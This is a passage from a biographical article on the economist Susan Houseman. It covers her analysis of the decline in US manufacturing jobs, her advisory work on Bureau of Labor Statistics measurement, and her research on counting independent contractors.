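Houseman then applied the accounting formula to the years from 1977 to 2016, when factory employment growth lagged the private sector's by about 2.5 percentage points a year. With computers included, higher productivity growth accounted for 85 percent of the gap and slower output growth for 15 percent. With computers excluded, productivity accounted for 39 percent and output for 61 percent. Excluding computers therefore removes the main statistical evidence for the automation view, but it does not show why output grew so slowly.

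The remaining 39 percent does not measure automation either. Houseman cited a study of furniture makers by the economist Thomas Holmes. Imports from Asia closed most of the large American plants that made wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, which takes skilled handwork. Of the two big survivors Holmes investigated, one sold furniture that customers assembled themselves, and the other imported all its wooden furniture from China. When the most labor-intensive production leaves the country, average output per worker rises even without new machines.

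Houseman most harshly criticized a widely cited report from Ball State University. Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj used a version of the formula in it to attribute most of the lost manufacturing jobs to productivity growth. In computers and electronics, they attributed 3.9 million unfilled jobs to productivity growth from 2000 to 2010, more than five times the number of jobs the industry lost. Houseman called the claim absurd because building a better computer does not take fewer people.

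She relied on other economists' research to explain the decline after 2000. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labor markets with more and less exposure to Chinese imports and linked those imports to a quarter of the fall in factory employment from 1990 to 2007. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar attributed 13 percent of the decline from 1993 to 2011 to multinational companies that bought inputs abroad. Douglas Campbell estimated that the strong dollar led to the loss of 1.5 million factory jobs between 1995 and 2008. The estimates cover different years and overlapping causes, so they cannot simply be added up.

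Research on automation found much less. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied industries that invested heavily in information technology. Once they left out computer makers, the link between this investment and productivity growth largely disappeared. Where productivity rose quickly in these industries, output fell. Automation should have cut costs and raised output, so the pattern looks more like the effect of import competition. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that automation affected factory work most in the 1980s and much less by the 2000s.

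Houseman concluded that trade and globalization were the major factor in the sudden job losses of the 2000s, and that there was no evidence that automation sped up in those years. The studies directly support her conclusion about automation. Her conclusion about trade is more of an inference, because none of the trade estimates accounts for most of the losses. She bases it on evidence that several kinds of foreign competition contributed to the losses and on the lack of support for automation, the main rival explanation.

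### Objections and replies

Some economists attribute the decline to consumers spending more of their money on services as they grow richer. Houseman found that this explanation fits the years before 2000, when consumption of manufactured goods grew more slowly than consumption of services. After 2000, consumption of manufactured goods grew faster than consumption of services, yet output at American factories outside the computer industry barely rose. Her argument is weaker if the consumption figures include computers, because the quality adjustments that inflate output may also exaggerate how many more goods people bought.

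Robots are the best-known form of automation, and Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that they could greatly reduce employment and wages in the future. Houseman replied that companies had installed too few robots to explain much of the decline in manufacturing jobs so far. Factories also automate with other equipment, however, so the argument that automation in general explains little of the decline depends more on the studies of information technology and routine work.

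Trade and technology also affect each other, which makes their effects harder to separate. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that industries more exposed to a 2000 change in US trade policy toward China lost more jobs, partly because some American firms responded by investing in labor-saving technology. Trade and technology both caused those losses. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018) examined detailed data on firms and plants from 1977 to 2012 and found support for both explanations, but had great difficulty estimating how much either contributed overall. Houseman agrees that no study can divide the losses neatly between the two, so "trade, not robots" oversimplifies her position.

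The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the decline mainly to technology and changing tastes, arguing that output has risen and that factory jobs have disappeared abroad too, even in China. But computers distort the output figures. The foreign comparison is a better argument, at least about the long run. Manufacturing's share of private employment in the United States fell from 35 percent in 1953 to just under 10 percent in 2016, and it has fallen in other rich countries too. Houseman, however, treats the drop after 2000 as a separate event. She cited a US government analysis of the five largest manufacturing economies from 1998 to 2014, in which only Japan had a percentage loss similar to America's. Japan's working-age population shrank by over 9 percent in those years, while America's grew by more than 16 percent.

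### The public debate

Houseman has often made this argument to a wider audience. In 2014 she and the economist Dean Baker wrote in *Roll Call* that full employment required more manufacturing jobs and a smaller trade deficit. In 2016 Binyamin Appelbaum wrote in the *New York Times* that American manufacturing could not revive because it had never collapsed. Houseman replied in the Upjohn Institute's *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?* that analysts like him had misread the numbers.

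That October, during the presidential campaign, Jared Bernstein interviewed her for the *Washington Post* in *Don't blame the robots!*, which the Coalition for a Prosperous America reposted. She gave automation a larger role than the headline suggests. She said that factories had automated, but so had the rest of the economy, and that the massive job losses came from automation combined with very weak growth in output, which she blamed largely on globalization.

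Houseman's views on trade policy were moderate, although the coalition campaigns for American producers. She called Donald Trump's plans to tear up trade agreements and raise tariffs bad ideas, because other countries would retaliate and American factories depend on imported parts. She wanted negotiators to avoid terms that would cause large layoffs, and the government to stop trading partners from holding down their currencies. She also favored tax reform, research subsidies and help for displaced workers. In her 2018 paper, she explains why the speed of job losses worries her. Long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling Pennsylvania firms lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings over the long term, and people laid off in weak local labor markets do worse.

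Her later statements were cautious about the exact role of trade. In February 2018 she told the Michigan radio station WMUK that trade was at least one cause of the decline (*Trade, Automation And Manufacturing Jobs*, 2018). That September she wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the cause was difficult to pin down, but that economists had been too quick to dismiss trade (quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Susan Houseman pens piece on the decline in U.S. manufacturing employment*).

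The automation view remained popular. Bernstein and Baker (2019) noted that in almost every Democratic presidential debate that year, someone had blamed automation for massive job losses. When Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that trade was a bigger cause, an Associated Press fact-checker disputed her claim. Houseman's 2025 estimates of agency workers in factories complicate both accounts, because some of the jobs missing from the official count had moved to staffing agencies and were still done in factories.

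In May 2025 the economics website EconoFact interviewed Robert Lawrence, a Harvard economist whom Houseman had cited as a leading proponent of the automation view. The interview, *Can Manufacturing Still Provide Inclusive Growth?* (Lawrence, 2025), opened with a 1984 Bruce Springsteen song about a textile mill closing. Textile jobs were disappearing long before the surge of Chinese imports, but Houseman attributes those losses to trade as well, because production was moving to developing countries.

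## Research director at the Upjohn Institute and adviser on official statistics

Houseman criticized official statistics in print while helping the agencies improve them. From 2012 she chaired a committee of outside experts that advised the BLS, and from 2017 she also managed the Upjohn Institute's research.

### Running the research department

Houseman's curriculum vitae, *Vita* (2024), dates her start as vice president and director of research to 2017. The Upjohn Institute publicly announced the appointment in *New appointments announced* on March 29, 2018.

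The Upjohn Institute's prospectus for her successor compared the director's influence over research to that of an academic department's chair. The director reports to the president, supervises 14 researchers and support staff, and steers them toward some shared priorities while supporting their individual interests. The director also hires new researchers and brings in some outside grants. The job leaves room for the director's own research, and Houseman's 2018 paper on manufacturing jobs and her main work on independent contractors both date from her years as director. From March 2019 she reported to Michael Horrigan, who had spent more than 32 years at the BLS and had run its inflation and employment programs.

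Alfonso Flores-Lagunes, an economics professor at Syracuse University who specializes in evaluating government programs, succeeded Houseman as research director on May 1, 2024. The Upjohn Institute (2024) announced that she would become a full-time senior economist.

### The BLS Technical Advisory Committee

The Technical Advisory Committee advised the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on statistical methods and other technical problems in collecting and analyzing data. *BLS Technical Advisory Committee*, a bureau web page from April 2024, names 16 members, including economists, statisticians, survey researchers and data scientists. One was Marshall Reinsdorf, who had used consumer prices to test Houseman's argument about offshoring. The committee usually met twice a year and held more than 20 meetings between June 2012 and May 2024.

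In The Dispatch's *Elimination of Economic Advisory Groups Raises Alarms*, Houseman explained that the BLS constantly updates its surveys and relied on the committee to think through the changes and carry them out. She gave the example of revisions to employment figures. The monthly job count comes from a sample of employers, and once a year the BLS corrects it against a fuller count. After a large downward correction in August 2024, Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, accused the Biden administration of inflating the numbers. Houseman said the committee would help the agency with exactly this kind of problem.

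David Wilcox, who chaired a similar panel serving the BLS and two other agencies, said officials brought unfinished work to its meetings and asked how the members would handle the hard parts. Avinash Collis, a member of Wilcox's panel, advised the agencies on how to make their new figures on artificial intelligence comparable with one another.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) announced that the Labor Department was renewing the Technical Advisory Committee. In March 2025 the Trump administration terminated it, along with a committee of BLS data users. The administration deleted the committees' web pages without publishing a notice, two weeks after the Commerce Department had closed Wilcox's panel. A Labor Department spokesperson told The Dispatch that the committees had fulfilled their purposes and that ending them would not affect how the BLS functions.

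The first half of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the committee's work, since a changing economy keeps producing new measurement problems. Closing the committee also saved little money, because its members were volunteers who received only their travel expenses. Houseman said that she did not want to exaggerate, that the BLS staff were very good and that she was not worried about the next two or three years. She was concerned about the longer term, when the agency would have no systematic way of getting outside advice. Horrigan expected the staff to keep hearing from experts at conferences, but more haphazardly.

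If Houseman is right, the damage will take years to appear, and by then it will be hard to separate from other losses. On August 1, 2025, Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer after a weak jobs report, accusing her without evidence of manipulating it. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the BLS suspended the collection of consumer prices in parts of the country for lack of staff and money. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues reported in *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) that the agency's workforce had fallen by about a fifth since 2024. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed BLS economist Brett Matsumoto as the new commissioner by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

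There is no sign that the government has revived the Technical Advisory Committee. Houseman's outdated page at the Upjohn Institute still lists her as the committee's chair.

### The National Academies panel

In 2019 and 2020, Houseman also chaired a National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine panel on how to modernize the Contingent Worker Supplement, a set of questions the BLS first added to its monthly household survey in 1995. The supplement is still the main official source on alternative work arrangements, such as agency, on-call and independent contract work. After the 2005 round, the BLS had no funding to repeat it until 2017, and by then people were finding work through apps that did not exist when the agency wrote the questions. The BLS therefore commissioned the National Academies, which advise the US government, to recommend changes.

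The National Academies' *Measuring Alternative Work Arrangements for Research and Policy* (2020) found that the supplement missed a good deal of work because it covered only the main jobs of people who had reported in the monthly survey that they worked in the previous week. Someone paid to look after a neighbor's children may not think of that as employment, and so may never be asked the supplement's questions. One week is also a short period in which to measure occasional work. Bank records showed that most people who earn money through online platforms do so in three or fewer months of the year.

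The supplement could also misclassify workers. The monthly survey asks people whether they work for an organization or are self-employed, but not whether they are the organization's employees. A contractor who works every day on one company's projects can truthfully answer that they work for the company, and will then be counted as an employee. The supplement was supposed to catch such cases, but it described independent contractors as people who obtain customers on their own, and a contractor with a single long-standing client may not think that describes them.

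The panel's main recommendations were to

- ask people who report no job, or only one, about other paid work, over the past month as well as the past week;
- ask about second jobs, including whether they are independent contract work;
- define independent contractors broadly, and explain that they are not employees of their clients or have no taxes taken out of their pay;
- ask all employees how far their hours vary, who sets their schedule and how much notice they get;
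- cut back the questions on how long people expect their jobs to last, which respondents found hard to answer.

To make room, the panel suggested that the BLS consider dropping its questions on temporary help agencies and contract companies, although Houseman had studied these workers for more than two decades. Household surveys undercount agency workers, a problem she had already encountered in her factory research, and surveys of businesses are better suited to measuring this kind of work.

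The BLS followed some of this advice. In the July 2023 round it asked about second jobs for the first time, and its *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024) reported that 1.9 million people, or 22.8 percent of those with more than one job, were independent contractors on the second. The agency also dropped the phrase about obtaining customers. According to its *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024), it replaced its 2017 questions on app-based work, which had not worked as intended, after considering the panel's recommendations, among others. But it changed the core questions only slightly, and it still counts agency workers and jobs that people do not expect to last.

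The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) repeated the supplement in May 2025 and planned another round for July 2026. Its *Summary of changes for 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* proposed asking about platform work over the previous four weeks and including people without a job, much as the panel had advised for all kinds of work. Kaplan, Walker and Narine (2026), in *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*, described trials of the new questions in late 2025. Elsewhere the BLS kept many of the old questions so that it could compare the results with earlier years. The panel's advice has a real drawback here, since a better question can break a series that goes back to 1995.

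### Counting independent contractors

The panel drew some of its evidence on miscoded contractors from a survey that its chair had helped design. Houseman, Abraham, Brad Hershbein of the Upjohn Institute and the sociologist Beth Truesdale wanted to know how many independent contractors are wrongly recorded as employees in household surveys. The number matters for policy because minimum-wage and overtime laws do not protect independent contractors, who also have no right to unionize and usually cannot claim unemployment insurance or workers' compensation.

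*The Independent Contractor Workforce* (Abraham, Hershbein and colleagues, 2023) began with six focus groups, in which 22 contractors in and around a Midwestern city talked about their jobs. Many described themselves as "working for" their clients. A freelance journalist told people he worked for the local newspaper because the full explanation took too long. Uber drivers said they worked for Uber and did not regard the passengers as their customers. In a separate interview, a woman who walked dogs for five clients considered herself an employee of all five, though none took taxes out of her pay.

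The researchers then added 14 questions to a national Gallup telephone survey. About 61,000 people aged 18 to 80 answered in four waves between May 2018 and March 2019. Gallup first asked whether they had worked for an employer in the past seven days, even for an hour. Everyone who said yes got one of two follow-up questions, chosen at random. One was whether they were an employee or an independent contractor, independent consultant or freelance worker. The other avoided those terms, which the focus groups had understood in different ways, by asking whether the employer took any taxes out of their pay.

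Among people who had said they worked for an employer, 9.9 percent were in fact independent contractors on at least one job, and 8.0 percent on their main job. The share on at least one job was 10.9 percent with the direct question and 8.9 percent with the tax question. Errors were most common among people who had several employers or worked few hours. A third of those who worked less than 15 hours a week for an employer were contractors on at least one job, compared with 7.6 percent of those who worked 30 hours or more.

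About 83 of every 100 workers in the Gallup survey at first appeared to be employees on their main job. After follow-up questions, nearly seven of those 83 were reclassified as independent contractors, joining another eight who had already identified themselves that way. Independent contractors then made up 14.8 percent of all workers, more than double the 6.9 percent in the BLS supplement of May 2017.

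| Main job | Gallup survey, 2018–19 | BLS supplement, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 76.1% | 89.0% |
| Independent contractor who reported being self-employed | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| Independent contractor first recorded as an employee | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Other self-employed | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Informal work only | 1.1% | – |

*Workers aged 18 to 79. The BLS supplement did not ask about informal work. Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

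Miscoded workers account for more than 70 percent of the gap between the two estimates of independent contracting. Abraham and colleagues give several reasons why the BLS found so few of these workers. The supplement told respondents that contractors find their own customers, and asked about contract work well after the question about employers. It did not ask on-call workers and day laborers about contract work. About half of its answers came from another member of the household, who may not know how the worker gets paid.

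By 2023 the BLS had removed the wording about customers, but the measured share of independent contractors rose only to 7.4 percent. Unless contracting itself had declined in the meantime, that wording cannot explain most of the gap.

The correction also changes which groups appear most likely to be independent contractors. In the BLS data, independent contracting is most common among white workers. Once the Gallup figures include the miscoded workers, it is more common among Black and Hispanic workers and among people with no more than a high school education. The educational difference disappears after controlling for hours, region and occupation, but the racial and ethnic differences remain. The survey also found that 19.0 percent of workers had a second job or other paid activity, compared with 5.2 percent in the BLS data.

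The study's main weakness is its response rate of only 8 to 10 percent. Gallup weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and region, but weighting cannot correct the result if contractors were more willing to take the call than employees of the same background. The share of other self-employed people was also double the BLS figure, so Gallup may have reached too many people who work for themselves. The researchers acknowledged this concern but pointed out that the Health and Retirement Study finds more than twice as much self-employment among workers aged 53 and over as a comparable BLS-style survey does.

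Tax records support the finding that many people misreport their status. When Abraham and others matched survey answers to tax returns for 2015, they estimated that 5 million people had reported only wages to the survey but only self-employment income to the tax authorities, and that about 1.4 million had done the reverse.

The wording of the follow-up question matters more for some groups than for others. Among workers aged 18 to 24, the tax question classified 17.9 percent as contractors and the direct question 11.8 percent. An employee paid in cash off the books could truthfully answer that no one withheld taxes, so the tax question may count some employees as contractors.

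The study compares two ways of asking about contracting at roughly the same date, so it does not show that contracting has doubled over time. The miscoding is in how people answered a survey, so the study also does not show that employers broke the law. The case for adding follow-up questions is much stronger than the case for any particular total. The *ILR Review*, a labor research journal, published the article in 2024.

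### Other posts and the 2023 prize

Houseman has also belonged since 2013 to the Conference on Research in Income and Wealth, a group of measurement specialists at the National Bureau of Economic Research. From 2016 to 2022 she co-directed the labor statistics program of IZA, a research institute in Bonn. Her IZA profile describes this role in the past tense, although the Upjohn Institute's page still lists it as current. She chaired the American Statistical Association's section on business and economic statistics in 2020–21 and sat on a National Academy of Engineering panel on options for a national smart manufacturing plan from 2022 to 2024.

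In 2022 she co-chaired the Job Quality Measurement Initiative's committee on federal statistics. The initiative was a joint project of private foundations and the Labor Department. The next year she led the work arrangements group of a panel advising the BLS on its planned National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which will follow a new generation through their working lives. Sojourner, Houseman and colleagues presented the panel's advice in the *BLS NLSY26 Employment and Work Arrangements Content Advisory Report*.

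The Society of Labor Economists awarded Houseman its 2023 prize for contributions to data and measurement. The prize committee cited her leadership of the BLS committee and the National Academies panel, the new evidence on independent contractors, and *Measuring Globalization*, the collection she edited with Michael Mandel. Much of the cited work helped agencies improve their figures. The prize committee's chair, John Haltiwanger, was her colleague on the BLS committee, and its members included McEntarfer, who later became BLS commissioner. Houseman has since returned to full-time research and, with Dey, published the 2025 estimates of how many agency workers American factories use.
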